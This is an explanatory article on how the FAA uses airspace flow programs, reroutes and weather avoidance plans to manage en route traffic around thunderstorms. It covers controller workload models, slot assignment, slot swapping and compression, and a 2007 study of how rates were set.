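# Airspace flow programs, playbook reroutes and severe weather avoidance planning

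## Why does a thunderstorm far from any airport delay flights?

Airspace flow programs, playbook reroutes and severe weather avoidance plans are tools for keeping air traffic moving around thunderstorms in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, uses them when more flights are heading for a region of airspace than its controllers can handle. An airspace flow program holds flights at their departure airports so that they enter the region at a set rate. A playbook reroute sends flights along a different path that the controllers involved have agreed on in advance. A severe weather avoidance plan covers one storm and lists the routes that will probably close, their replacements and the restrictions that airlines should expect. All three are part of traffic flow management, which AOPA's *Traffic Flow Management*, a guide for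 private pilots, describes as making sure that too many airplanes don't arrive in one place at the same time.

### Sectors, centers and the Command Center

Between airports, jets fly through what controllers call en route airspace. In the contiguous United States, 20 FAA facilities known as centers control this airspace. Each center covers several states and divides its territory by geography and altitude into sectors, which are blocks of airspace small enough for one controller or a small team to work. According to AVweb's *Air Route Traffic Control*, a busy area may have one sector below 18,000 feet, another from there to 28,000 and a third above that, while Albuquerque Center has a sector that runs from the ground to 60,000 feet because restricted airspace keeps most airliners out. Under FAA's *Part 2. Air Route Traffic Control Centers*, the standard crew is one radar controller and one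 associate. When a flight reaches the edge of a sector, its controller hands it off to the next controller, who accepts responsibility for it, and the pilot changes radio frequency.

The Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, ranks above the centers. The FAA set it up in 1970 to combine several older flow-control offices. It manages traffic flow nationally and approves reroutes and flow programs. About five thousand aircraft are over the United States at any moment, according to AVweb's *The Invisible Hand*. The Command Center oversees them all, but it has no sectors or radio frequencies of its own and does not speak to pilots.

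### What one controller can handle

The sky in a sector has much more room than its controllers can use. Controllers with radar must normally keep en route aircraft five nautical miles apart horizontally or, at most jet altitudes, 1,000 feet apart vertically. A sector packed to those standards would hold far more traffic than any controller team accepts, as Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, pointed out. Their explanation is that the controller's time runs out first, and they wrote the fraction of that time in use, *G*, as a sum of four kinds of work:

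$$G = G_b + \tau_t\frac{N}{T} + \tau_r\frac{N}{P} + \tau_c B\,\frac{N(N+1)}{Q}$$

*N* is the average number of aircraft in the sector. The first term is background work, such as setting up displays, which doesn't depend on traffic. The second is taking in and handing off flights, which takes τ<sub>t</sub> seconds per flight and happens more often when the crossing time *T* is short. The third is routine checking, which takes τ<sub>r</sub> seconds per aircraft every *P* seconds. The last is conflict work, which involves detecting and separating pairs of aircraft that would otherwise pass too close. Each conflict takes τ<sub>c</sub> seconds, *Q* is the volume of the sector, and *B* is a constant that depends on closing speeds and separation distances.

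The last term matters most when a sector is busy, because the number of possible pairs of aircraft grows roughly with the square of the traffic. In an example from Welch and colleagues, a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles, conflicts take about 10 percent of the controller's time with eight aircraft and about 38 percent with sixteen. At sixteen, the four terms together reach 80 percent, the load at which controllers in earlier simulations said they could take no more. Real sectors of that size also peak at about sixteen aircraft.

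The model's split between kinds of work is uncertain, so it is a better guide to total workload than to the parts. In *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*, Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013) fitted the model to peak traffic in sectors across the country and found alternative sets of values that changed average conflict work by a third but average capacity by only 2 percent. They also tuned the fit to place about 95 percent of the observed peaks at or below the calculated limit, which means the 95 percent figure cannot count as a test of the model.

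A 2005 rule change gives better evidence that a sector usually reaches the limit of what its controller can handle before it runs out of room. Until that January, aircraft above 29,000 feet had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically. The FAA then halved the distance, which nearly doubled the number of usable cruising levels up to 41,000 feet. If room had been the constraint, sector limits should have risen sharply. FAA's *Report on S2K+5 Initiatives* (2005) records that airlines were told at meetings that spring that limits in large sectors would not rise, because the old levels could already hold as many aircraft as a controller could control. The extra levels did make the work easier, and Houston Center raised its limits over the Gulf of Mexico, so room has some effect.

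Adding controllers raises the limit. In January 2025 the FAA split an overloaded sector of Jacksonville Center in two at about 37,000 feet. According to FAA's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity*, the old sector had a peak capacity of 21 aircraft in fifteen minutes. The two new sectors cover the same airspace and have capacities of 20 and 21. But sectors cannot be split indefinitely, because each new one needs a crew, a workstation and a radio frequency, and in 2005 the FAA was already short of frequencies. Very small sectors also work badly, because flights cross them quickly and meet often. Welch and colleagues put the best flow at about 120 flights an hour in a sector of 5,000 cubic nautical miles, but only about 50 in one of 2,000.

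For daily use, the FAA long relied on a much cruder calculation that allowed 36 seconds of a controller's time for each flight. An FAA official explained in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025) that this figure came from observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches. A sector that flights cross in ten minutes could therefore have 17 aircraft in it at once, and no sector could have more than 18. The FAA now starts from a fuller model of the controller's tasks and sets the threshold at 90 percent of the available time. Traffic may exceed the resulting number, called the Monitor Alert Parameter, but when a forecast shows that it will, the center's traffic managers have to look at the sector and decide what to do. FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* also lets them adjust the number when conditions change, and lists thunderstorms as the first example.

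### What a storm does to the limit

Pilots avoid flying through thunderstorms when they can, and a mature storm can be too tall to fly over, so they ask to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Each request adds to the controller's work. *Four seasons in a day* (2019), from the British air traffic control provider NATS, explains that controllers can handle fewer aircraft as that work grows. Aviation Week's *Getting Pummeled by Hail, Part 2* describes another difficulty that passengers and even pilots rarely see. Controllers ordinarily know where streams of traffic cross, but on a storm day aircraft converge at new points that move with the weather, and a turn that suits one pilot may create trouble in the next sector.

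Losing airspace to a storm also increases conflicts between aircraft. Suppose a storm fills half of the 10,000-cubic-mile sector described above and the sixteen aircraft move into the other half. In the model, they would come into conflict twice as often, and conflict work alone would take up more than three-quarters of the controller's time. To get back under the 80 percent limit, the sector would have to shed about four of the sixteen aircraft, even without counting the extra attention each one needs.

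Welch and colleagues estimated that extra attention from traffic on 28 days of bad weather in eight centers. The best fit was roughly 45 seconds more for each flight that has to go around weather, plus 12 seconds more for each hand-off that the weather affects. Experienced controllers gave a similar estimate of 45 to 60 seconds per reroute (Cho, 2011). With both effects in the model, a sector's capacity falls steeply as a storm spreads, then drops sharply toward zero once the storm covers more than about 80 percent of the sector. Most of the weather on those 28 days covered less than half of a sector, so the results for high coverage are based on fewer cases.

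The surplus traffic has to stay out of the sector because, as Evans (2001) warned, an overloaded controller might let two aircraft come too close together. A flight crosses many sectors, and its route can carry only as much traffic as the sector with the least capacity. Thunderstorms over the Ohio Valley can therefore delay travelers hundreds of miles away, holding a New York flight at the gate in Chicago even when skies are clear in both cities.

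Airspace capacity during a storm is also hard to plan around because it changes quickly. Robinson, DeLaura and colleagues (2008) mapped the same sectors at 1:00, 1:30, 1:45 and 2:00 p.m. Eastern time on 16 July 2005 in *Initial Studies of an Objective Model to Forecast Achievable Airspace Flow Program*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Colors on the maps show the share of each sector's normal flow lost to the storms. The pattern changes from map to map, and the researchers conclude that capacity can change substantially in 15 to 30 minutes. A flight that takes off two hours away will meet conditions that have changed several times since its departure.

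These estimates are based on radar measurements of rain and storm height, not counts of flights. Martin (2007) describes the method, which estimates how passable each route through a sector is and weights the routes by their normal traffic. It assumes that aircraft stay within the usual bounds of their routes, so it leaves out the extra work of steering them along unfamiliar ones. If controllers had to do much of that work, a sector that looks half open on the map could probably take less than half its normal traffic.

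### The tools before 2006

The FAA calls any measure that slows, spaces, holds or reroutes traffic to match demand to capacity a traffic management initiative. When a storm blocked en route airspace, the FAA had four main kinds to choose from. A miles-in-trail restriction sets a minimum distance between successive aircraft in a stream, usually at the boundary between two facilities. A ground stop keeps every flight that meets some description on the ground, such as all departures that would enter a certain sector. It usually comes with little or no warning, and it is so restrictive that FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* tells managers to look for alternatives first. Reroutes send flights another way. A ground delay program protects an airport. The Command Center gives each inbound flight an arrival slot, then subtracts the flying time to get an expect departure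 clearance time, which is when the flight may take off.

Each of these tools suits a particular kind of problem. A ground delay program suits fog at San Francisco, and traffic can fly around an isolated storm. *Airspace Flow Programs (AFPs)*, from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, says the tools were not suited to weather that covers a large part of the country. *Reducing Flight Delays Through Better Traffic Management* says that as of 2005 the FAA had no effective strategy for large storms across the main routes of the Northeast. The team that designed the replacement wrote that paper, but FAA staff were saying much the same.

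The Command Center used a makeshift method called "GDP in support of SWAP", meaning ground delay programs in support of a severe weather avoidance plan. If storms threatened the airspace west of New York, it would run ground delay programs for several big airports beyond that airspace, even if the weather at the airports themselves was fine. Many of the flights bound for those airports would have crossed the storm area, so delaying all flights to them reduced traffic in that area.

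Delaying flights according to their destination airport was a poor way to reduce traffic near a distant storm. Suppose the storm is over Ohio and the program covers Newark. A flight from Miami to Newark is delayed even though it flies up the coast and never goes near Ohio. Meanwhile, a flight that crosses Ohio to a smaller airport outside the program leaves on time and adds traffic to the sector that needs relief.

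At the seven meetings of spring 2005, airlines called the method a last resort and complained that the same large airports kept taking the delays for airspace that everybody used. According to the FAA report, managers picked those airports because cutting traffic there had the most effect, and because much of the traffic at smaller airports is unscheduled, so the Command Center learned of it only at the last minute. Business-jet operators could not see why delays were very long at Teterboro, New Jersey, and short at White Plains, New York, a few miles away. The FAA could exempt flights that would stay clear of the weather, but this took a lot of manual work on evenings when its staff had no time to spare.

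AIN's *FAA launches new program to manage en route traffic* (2006) goes further and reports that the old method did not slow demand in the storm airspace at all. This claim is hard to reconcile with the experience of the managers, who thought the method crude but effective enough to keep for days when nobody could predict where storms would form. They had used it only a couple of times in 2004, and the overall view of those uses was favorable.

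Pressure for something better had been building since the summer of 2000. That year, delays, cancellations and diversions affected more than one in four airline flights and about 163 million passengers, and late arrivals rose nearly 18 percent from 1999. Storms in en route airspace caused only part of the disruption. When the FAA and the airlines reviewed the season, the airlines asked for yearly talks, and the first round of joint training brought controllers together with dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights. Five years later, a working group of FAA and industry specialists was designing a delay program that would apply directly to a region of airspace.

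Any such program has the same two remedies as the makeshift approach. A flight whose path crosses a sector affected by a storm can wait on the ground until the sector has room for it, or it can fly around the sector. The detour burns more fuel and gives a controller in another sector, which may already be busy, one more aircraft to watch.

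## How does an airspace flow program hold flights to a rate?

On 1 May 2006 the FAA began using the airspace flow program (AFP), the tool that the working group had designed. FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), the agency's manual for its traffic managers, describes the AFP as a merger of two technologies. One drew a line or region on a map of the airspace and listed the flights due to cross it. The other was the Flight Schedule Monitor, software that the FAA had used for ground delay programs since January 1998, according to FAA's *Flight Schedule Monitor User's Guide* (2016). The software's method of calculating take-off times for flights to an airport would also work for flights crossing a line in the airspace.

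The FAA started with six ready-made lines for traffic into the Northeast, most of them along the borders between centers. *AFP Concept*, an FAA paper from the launch, explains that familiar borders would let controllers and airlines see which flights an AFP included and which routes would avoid it. The six lines were meant for storms around New York, Boston and Washington and in the Ohio Valley. The FAA has since added more, and NBAA, the business aviation association, lists uses unrelated to storms, such as holiday traffic to Florida and the loss of a radar or a radio frequency. Managers can also draw a new line for a single occasion.

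### From a line on the map to a take-off time

Traffic managers begin with a flow evaluation area, usually a line across the routes that worry them, though it can be a circle, a polygon or an existing sector. At this stage they use it only to count flights. If the count looks too high, the area becomes a flow constrained area, and managers look for ways to reduce traffic through it. According to NBAA, they may try miles-in-trail restrictions or reroutes first and turn to an AFP if those are not enough.

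Filters then narrow the count to selected flights. FAA's *Airspace Flow Program* (2006), the circular that introduced the program to pilots, gives the example of a line in western Pennsylvania that applies from 12,000 to 60,000 feet and only to flights landing within New York or Boston Center. The list would include a flight from Chicago to Newark at 35,000 feet but not a flight from Chicago to London that crossed the line at the same height, although controllers beyond the line would still have to handle the London flight.

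The list has to include flights with no filed plan yet, because the program may start hours before they leave. FAA's *Airspace Flow Program* (2008), which replaced the first circular, names three sources: filed flight plans, early notices of airlines' intended routes, and the routes flights have taken in the past. The software updates the list about every five minutes.

The Command Center next chooses the program rate, which is the number of listed flights that may cross the line each hour, and tests different rates, hours and filters in the software. If there is time, it sends out a proposal and discusses it with the affected centers and operators in a conference call before issuing the program.

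The software divides each hour into slots, and one flight can cross the line in each slot. Exempt flights get slots first, and the rest follow in the order of their original schedule, according to FAA's *Ground Delay Program, Airspace Flow Program, and Substitution Message Processing* (2005), the specification airlines used to prepare their own systems. The software then works out each flight's expect departure clearance time (EDCT) as in a ground delay program, except that it counts the flying time only as far as the line. A flight with a slot at 18:15 that needs 50 minutes to reach the line has to take off at 17:25.

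Each airline receives a list of its flights, slots and departure times, and the control tower gives each pilot the flight's departure time. A flight may take off up to five minutes before or after its EDCT. A crew that expects to miss this window has to ask for a new time.

### Eight flights at the line

Suppose eight flights, none of them exempt, are due to reach a line two minutes apart, starting at 18:00. If the program rate is 12 an hour, a slot comes up every five minutes.

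| Flight | Due at the line | Slot | Delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:00 | 18:00 | 0 |
| 2 | 18:02 | 18:05 | 3 |
| 3 | 18:04 | 18:10 | 6 |
| 4 | 18:06 | 18:15 | 9 |
| 5 | 18:08 | 18:20 | 12 |
| 6 | 18:10 | 18:25 | 15 |
| 7 | 18:12 | 18:30 | 18 |
| 8 | 18:14 | 18:35 | 21 |

The delays add up to 84 minutes, an average of ten and a half per flight. Each flight waits three minutes longer than the one before it, because a flight comes due every two minutes but a slot opens only every five. If traffic kept up that pace for an hour, the thirtieth flight would wait 87 minutes. The queue shrinks only when fewer than 12 flights an hour come due, so a flight near the end of a busy period can have a long delay even if the weather is already improving.

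A flight may take off up to five minutes before or after its EDCT, and each slot in this example is only five minutes long. If the fourth flight took off five minutes early and the third left on time, both could reach the line at 18:10. An AFP therefore controls how many flights cross in an hour much better than it controls the gap between one flight and the next, so controllers still have to space the flights.

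It also doesn't control where along the line they cross, so all eight could enter the same sector. FAA's *Traffic Management Initiative Interaction* (2013) describes the same problem in ground delay programs, which limit arrivals at the airport but don't account for which approach path the flights use. Controllers may then have to add miles-in-trail restrictions to even out the streams.

### Exempt flights and late filers

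An AFP cannot hold flights that are already in the air when it starts, so they are exempt. It can cover departures from the contiguous United States and some Canadian airports, but not from Europe. In 2006 AOPA, which represents private pilots, also got the FAA to exempt piston-engine aircraft from the new program.

Exempt flights still take up slots at the line, so the more flights are exempt, the more delay falls on the others. Suppose the fifth flight in the example is already in the air. It crosses at 18:08 as planned, and the software counts it against the 18:10 slot. The third and fourth flights each move back one slot and wait five minutes longer, while the last three wait as long as before.

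Flights that join the list after the program has started, which the FAA calls pop-ups, are harder to deal with. Most are flights whose operators file late, but a flight already on file can become one if a new route takes it across the line. Under the default method in 2005, a pop-up got roughly the average delay of the flights due in the same quarter of an hour, even if no slot was free when that delay ended. In the example, a ninth flight that filed late and was due at 18:14 would wait about ten and a half minutes and cross at about 18:25, when the sixth flight also crosses. It would wait half as long as the eighth flight, which was due at the same minute and had filed on time. Managers leave some room for pop-ups when they set up the program, to keep them from pushing traffic over the rate.

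The current default method sets aside empty slots instead. GDIT's *POPUP and Recontrol Flights in an AFP/GDP* (2025), a contractor briefing, explains that the software adds the average delay to the late flight's due time and looks for an empty slot near the result. If it finds none, the flight gets the longest delay the program allows. Some airlines had complained that late flights were going to the end of the queue, and something similar happens when the reserved slots run out.

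Filing on time does not always prevent this. In one of GDIT's examples, a flight from Charlotte to Aruba crosses two AFP lines, and the first program assigns it a departure time. The flight is then rerouted off the first line but still crosses the second. The second program has no suitable slot, so the flight gets the maximum delay of 180 minutes. In another example, which uses the older averaging method, a cargo flight in the same position gets 40 minutes. The two delays show how much can depend on whether a reserved slot is left, but they don't measure the difference between the methods, because the examples involve different programs and traffic.

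Small aircraft can also appear without notice when a pilot takes off in good weather under visual flight rules, which do not require a clearance for the route, and asks for one in the air. If the flight needs an EDCT, controllers can make it circle, send it around the AFP or offer it a landing on the way. The 2006 circular also listed letting it through with minimal delay, but the FAA dropped that option from the 2008 version.

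### Swapping slots and filling empty ones

Once an airline has its slots, it can decide which of its flights uses each one. Suppose one airline operates the third and sixth flights in the example, and the sixth is full of passengers with connections to make. The airline can give the sixth flight the 18:10 slot, which removes its delay, and move the third to the 18:25 slot, where it waits 21 minutes. The two flights' combined delay is still 21 minutes, and no other airline's flight has moved.

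The software checks every swap. Afterwards, the same set of flights must fill the same set of slots, one flight per slot, and all the flights must belong to the same program. Each flight's new crossing time cannot be earlier than its slot or more than 20 minutes after it. If any part of a request fails, the software rejects the whole request, so the airline always knows which changes went through. The Command Center can also suspend swapping.

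Pop-ups face tighter rules. Under the 2005 specification, an airline generally could not swap a late-filed flight that had received an average delay. After the next revision, the flight would have a proper slot, and the airline could move it earlier but could not use its slot to move another flight earlier. The FAA wanted to stop airlines from taking unfair advantage of late filing. Without such a rule, an airline could file flights it did not intend to operate and use their slots for other flights.

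An airline that cancels a flight keeps the flight's slot, which rewards it for canceling early. If it lost the slot as soon as it canceled, it would have a reason not to report flights that weren't going to leave, and their slots would go unused.

If the airline can't use the slot, the Command Center can fill it through compression, which moves later flights up. Suppose the third flight's airline cancels it and has no other flights in the program. The fourth flight moves up to 18:10, the fifth to 18:15, and the sixth through eighth also move up one slot each. These five flights each save five minutes, so the total delay for the seven remaining flights falls from 78 minutes to 53.

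The outcome is different if the airline that canceled also operates the eighth flight. That flight isn't due until 18:14, so it cannot use the 18:10 slot. Compression would move the fourth flight up to 18:10 and give its 18:15 slot to the eighth, cutting the eighth flight's delay from 21 minutes to one. The total delay is again 53 minutes, but the airline that canceled gets 20 of the 25 minutes saved. The FAA designed compression to give the owner of an empty slot as much benefit from it as possible before anyone else benefits.

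An airline deciding whether to cancel a flight may not want to wait for the results of compression. It can make the same trade through a slot credit substitution, by offering to give up the 18:10 slot if the eighth flight can have one between, say, 18:14 and 18:20. The software looks for other airlines' flights that it could move earlier to make this possible. If it finds them, it makes all the changes at once. Otherwise, it rejects the request and the airline keeps its slot.

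An airline can also hold an empty slot while it rearranges its schedule, but the hold lasts only through the next compression or revision, in case the airline forgets about it. AFPs now also use adaptive compression, which NBAA warns may change a flight's EDCT many times.

When the weather or traffic differs from the forecast, the Command Center revises the program and calculates new slots. It assigns them first to exempt flights and those in the air, then to flights that already had a departure time, then to any others. A lower rate therefore adds delay only to flights still on the ground, and doesn't slow the flights nearest the line if they have already left.

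If the storm clears or traffic falls well below capacity, the Command Center cancels the program, and flights still at the gate no longer have an EDCT. Releasing them all at once could cause the surge the program was meant to prevent, so under the manual the Command Center first plans their release with the centers and airlines.

### When several programs cover the same flight

A flight from Chicago to Newark may cross an AFP line on a day when Newark has a ground delay program. The ground delay program alone then sets its departure time, whichever program started first. A ground stop overrides both. If the stop ends while the AFP is still running, the flight gets a new EDCT. If a flight is subject to two AFPs, the earlier one normally controls it, but the Command Center can let the later one take over.

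A flight in Newark's ground delay program still has to cross the line, however, and a controller still has to handle it there, so the AFP has to count it. Suppose the fifth flight in the example is bound for Newark, and its departure time under Newark's program will bring it to the line at 18:30. The AFP treats that slot as taken. The sixth and seventh flights move up to 18:20 and 18:25, but the eighth has to stay at 18:35. If the software didn't count the Newark flight, it would also give the eighth flight the 18:30 slot, and two flights would cross in one slot.

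Newark's program spaces flights for the runway, so flights from several cities may leave at the right times for Newark and still reach the line together. The AFP cannot delay any of them. According to the FAA paper, these flights alone can exceed the AFP's rate.

It matters which program starts first. If the AFP is already running when Newark's program begins, Newark-bound flights get new departure times from Newark's program and reach the line earlier or later than scheduled under the AFP. The Command Center may then have to revise the AFP, which can further delay the other flights in it. The Command Center can avoid this by exempting the AFP's flights from Newark's program, but then Newark may get more arrivals than it can handle, and the non-exempt Newark flights have to share the remaining slots. In the paper's example, exempt flights wait 30 minutes on average and the others 90.

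The FAA advises starting the ground delay program first when most of an airport's traffic crosses the line and the airport itself may run short of capacity. This can mean issuing the program four to six hours before it takes effect, when the airport's forecast is less certain.

Until November 2016, flights that already had an AFP time went ahead of others when a ground delay program began. Flights that took off between the line and the airport were not in the AFP because they did not cross the line, so they got whatever slots were left. Since then, both groups have gone into the same queue, according to GDIT.

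Under FAA policy, a flight with an EDCT should not have to wait again, except for spacing restrictions that the Command Center has approved. In practice flights sometimes did wait again. The 2014 edition of the paper on interactions describes a "double penalty" caused by a separate system that meters arrivals into busy airports. When a metered flight was ready to taxi, the tower asked the center for a departure time, and the system calculated one without regard to the flight's EDCT. If the new time was later than the EDCT, the flight was delayed a second time.

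### What an operator can do

The simplest choice is to take the delay. A business jet with a flexible schedule can also leave early enough to cross before the program starts, or wait until it ends. Some operators use up the delay by landing at an airport on the way, but they have to arrange this with the Command Center or the flight may be delayed again when it leaves. A flight can occasionally pass underneath the AFP, but the floor is usually between 12,000 and 18,000 feet, which NBAA says may be too low for a longer flight.

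The operator can also file a route-out, a longer route that does not cross the line. The flight then loses its EDCT and its slot, so an airline with other flights in the program should swap slots first. For example, the airline with the third and sixth flights might plan to send the third around the storm. If it changes the route first, it loses the 18:10 slot and the sixth flight keeps its 15-minute delay. If it swaps the two flights first, the sixth crosses at 18:10 with no delay and the airline gives up the 18:25 slot instead.

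An airline keeps a canceled flight's slot only if the flight is on the AFP's list when the airline cancels it, so the FAA advises airlines that expect an AFP to wait until the list exists before canceling. Although the system rewards early cancellation, this rule gives airlines a reason to delay cancellations just when managers are estimating how much traffic to expect.

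## How is the rate chosen, and what happens when it is wrong?

The Command Center, the affected centers and the airlines negotiate the program rate in online meetings, first on the day before a storm and then every two hours on the day itself. They start from a baseline, roughly the number of flights that cross the line in a busy hour without restrictions, and cut it to allow for the weather. No formula gives the size of the cut. FAA's *NE AFP Strategy of Use Plan*, a November 2020 guide to the Northeast programs, calls this "not an exact science" and says managers need an intuitive knowledge of the airspace. The Command Center's severe weather staff collect everyone's views, including objections, and then decide.

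Most of the factors the FAA asks the negotiators to weigh describe the storm. They include its type, height, coverage and speed, when it should start and end, and whether it has gaps that aircraft can use. The negotiators also weigh confidence in the forecast and how precisely it places the storm. A storm over crowded airways disrupts traffic more than the same storm beside them, and its effect also depends on whether flights in the area are mostly cruising or are climbing and descending near their airports. Other factors are turbulence, weather at the airports and any other initiatives already reducing traffic.

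They also have to decide whether to favor arrivals or departures, which compete for the same airspace around New York. A higher rate helps arrivals but leaves less room for departures. If there are two programs, their rates may serve different purposes. When storms block Cleveland Center, for example, many flights go south through Washington Center, where the weather may be fine. The FAA may then run a second AFP there to limit the diverted traffic, at a rate that depends mainly on how many extra flights Washington Center can take.

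The type of storm can raise or lower the rate. Scattered storms leave gaps, which is a reason to let more flights through. But they also change quickly, so managers can't rely on fixed routes around them, and the FAA plan allows for a lower rate in that case. A solid line of storms blocks more airspace, but it may be easier to plan routes around it.

Managers can also vary the rate from hour to hour, usually lowering it as the storm builds and raising it as the storm fades. According to the plan, it is not unusual to lower it to between 25 and 50 percent in the worst hours.

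### Twenty storm days in 2007

Robinson's team at Lincoln Laboratory studied how managers set rates in 2007, the second year of AFPs, by examining every use of a line called A05 between mid-May and mid-October. A05 covered flights that entered the Northeast from the Great Lakes through Cleveland Center, and the FAA used it on 20 days, more than any other line. The guideline rates were 75 to 85 flights an hour for low-impact weather, 65 to 75 for medium-impact weather and 55 to 65 for high-impact weather.

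The FAA's training that year called for at least three hours' notice before a program began, but managers gave that much on only 10 of the 20 days. On average, they issued the program at 10:50 a.m. Eastern time and started it at 12:50 p.m. The first strong storms appeared 20 minutes later, and the weather was at its worst around 4:50 p.m. With two hours' notice, a flight from Los Angeles due at the line in the first hour was already in the air when the Command Center issued the program, so it was exempt.

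Managers set lower rates for more severe storms. The study compares the rates in force when the weather was at its worst, leaving out one day when the worst weather came before the program started.

| Type of storm | Days | Average rate (flights an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 9 | 69 |
| Clusters | 3 | 73 |
| Storms within a wider area of rain | 1 | 80 |
| Scattered cells | 6 | 82 |

Location seemed to matter about as much. The average rate was 71 flights an hour when the worst weather was in New York Center, 79 when it was in the eastern part of Cleveland Center and 83 when it was farther west. The two effects can't be separated in these data, because eight of the nine lines were at their worst over New York Center. Rates were also about 5 to 15 percent lower when managers had a high-confidence forecast of storms east of the line.

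Even so, the cuts may have been too small. A traffic manager at one of the centers told the researchers that a storm's effect on traffic doubles when it crosses from Cleveland's airspace into New York's, yet the average rate was only 10 to 15 percent lower there. The average rate for lines of storms, 69, was also above the range in the FAA's guidelines for high-impact weather.

Managers generally expected the third hour of a program to be the worst. When the programs started, the average rate for that hour was 81. By the time the weather reached its worst, the average rate was 74. Robinson and colleagues concluded that managers had overestimated the airspace's capacity by roughly 10 percent, and probably by more, since other restrictions were also reducing traffic by then.

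On 15 of the 20 days, managers added ground stops or ground delay programs for flights to New York or Philadelphia because of storms along the way. This count excludes restrictions for storms, low cloud or strong winds at the airports themselves. On the other five days, the weather was mostly limited in extent, scattered or far to the west. Three of those programs lasted less than three hours, and the researchers suggest they may not have been necessary.

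Managers lowered the rate of a running AFP on only six days, all with large, organized storms over New York Center. On all six they also used ground stops or ground delay programs for the New York airports. Managers had planned to run the AFPs until about 10:45 p.m. on average, but ended them around 7:30. The ground stops and delay programs probably help explain the early end, because they covered many of the flights and left the AFPs with less and less traffic to control.

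AFPs were supposed to replace ground delay programs as a way to relieve distant airspace, so when managers went back to ground delay programs, the researchers took it as a sign of over-delivery, which means letting through more flights than the airspace can take. That is reasonable for the days when managers also had to lower the rate. The evidence is weaker for the other days, because a ground delay program can limit arrivals at a particular airport and an AFP can't. According to the FAA's 2020 plan, the software for AFPs does not distinguish flights by destination, so an AFP may send an airport more arrivals than it can handle. By then, the FAA was recommending ground delay programs at the major airports alongside AFPs, and it reported that they had often spread out traffic so well that no AFP was needed. Some managers may have combined the two for the same reason in 2007. If so, it is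 still unclear, including to the researchers, why the ground delay programs held flights from most of the country's airports, even some whose routes were clear of storms.

### Why programs opened too high

A manager at the Command Center told Robinson's team that airlines pushed back on the rate for almost every proposed AFP. The manager thought the airlines didn't trust the forecasts and doubted that the programs would save as much delay as the FAA promised. They preferred to wait, because they would avoid the delay altogether if the storms never arrived, and ground stops, reroutes and other restrictions might work just as well if the storms did.

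To get an agreement, the Command Center almost always opened a program with high rates and lowered them later. By then, too many flights might already be on their way.

This account of the airlines' motives comes from the Command Center, and the study does not include the airlines' side. But it fits the study's finding that managers typically cut the rate for the first two hours by 5 percent between issuing a program and its start. The storms usually developed only after the program had started, so a change in the weather is unlikely to explain the cut. The cut makes sense if managers had expected from the beginning to need a lower rate and moved toward it once the program was in place.

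The forecasts also made a low rate hard to defend. On four of the six days when managers later cut the rate, a forecast made four to six hours ahead had put the storms in the right place with high confidence. But all four forecasts predicted sparse coverage, and days with that forecast could turn out very differently, so an airline had reason to object to a severe cut that morning.

Managers at the Command Center suspected another cause that had little to do with rates. Planes were fuller in the summer of 2007, so airlines were more reluctant to cancel flights. In earlier years, cancellations would have removed some of the traffic on a bad storm day. Without them, managers had to find other ways to reduce traffic.

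### From radar to a rate

Robinson and colleagues thought that negotiators would accept realistic rates more readily if they had an objective estimate of how much traffic the airspace could handle. They adapted a model from a tool that helps controllers choose departure routes out of New York. The model uses radar measurements, as Martin's sector estimates do, but applies them to the routes that cross an AFP line.

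The first step is to estimate the probability that a pilot would steer around the weather at each point on the map, for a given altitude. The model then treats each route as a strip 40 kilometers wide and divides it into segments of 55 kilometers, or about four minutes' flying. It finds the paths through each segment that avoid the worst weather and joins them into paths along the whole route. Each path has a choke point, where the usable gap is narrowest, and the model chooses the path with the widest one because traffic could use it most easily.

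Suppose a flight on that path still has to pass through weather that 70 percent of pilots would avoid. The model takes all the points near the choke point where the probability is at least 70 percent and averages them, giving the closest points the most weight. The result is the route's blockage, a number that in this case has to be between 0.7 and 1. The achievable throughput of the line, *F*, is then

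$$F(t)=\sum_i \left(1-B_i(t)\right)W_i(t)$$

where *B<sub>i</sub>* is the blockage of route *i* and *W<sub>i</sub>* is its normal traffic at that time of day in fair weather. The researchers measured normal traffic on three days without storms.

A storm may be some distance from the line, so the model calculates the blockage at four points on each route: where a flight would be ten minutes before it crosses the line, at the crossing, and ten and twenty minutes afterwards. It uses the highest of the four. If a route normally carries six flights in a quarter of an hour and its four blockages are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the model uses 0.5 and estimates that the route can carry three flights.

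The researchers tested the model on 1 June 2006, 27 July 2006 and 27 June 2007, three days when storms disrupted traffic across both A05 and A08, a line for traffic through Washington Center. They compared its estimates with the number of flights that crossed on each route in 15-minute periods. The median error was zero, and well over half of the estimates were within two aircraft of the actual count. The biggest exception was A08 on 27 June 2007, when traffic stayed above the estimate for about 11 hours. The researchers suspect that many of the extra flights had gone south to avoid the storms near A05. The model could not account for these diversions because it started from normal traffic on each route.

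These results show that the model could reproduce traffic on storm days when it was given the measured weather. The test didn't use forecasts, so the results don't show that the model could help anyone choose a rate in advance. They also don't show that the model measured capacity correctly, because the number of flights that cross a line on a storm day also depends on ground stops, reroutes and storms elsewhere. A low count may mean that the airspace was full, or that managers had kept flights away from it. Robinson and colleagues recommended further tests against forecasts and against models of controller workload.

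The test of 27 June 2007 suggests how one program can have both kinds of error on the same day. The researchers divided the traffic across A05 by destination. After the program began at 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, traffic at times exceeded the model's capacity estimates, even those based on its most generous assumptions. The rate may have been too high, or the program may have started too late. From about 7 p.m., traffic was below estimated capacity for all four destination groups (Boston, New York, Philadelphia and the Washington area), so if the estimates were right, capacity went unused.

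Forecasts one or two hours ahead could help correct such errors, because several major airports are within 30 to 60 minutes' flying time of the line. Managers could release flights from those airports when there was room, or hold them when there wasn't. At the time of the study, a group of FAA and airline specialists was also considering smaller programs within the larger one, each with its own rate, and removing assigned departure times for particular airports.

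### A baseline nobody could trace

The negotiators could choose a sensible percentage and still get the wrong rate if the baseline was wrong. When the FAA reviewed the baselines for its six standard Northeast lines, it found that nobody knew where they had come from and that records of their history no longer existed.

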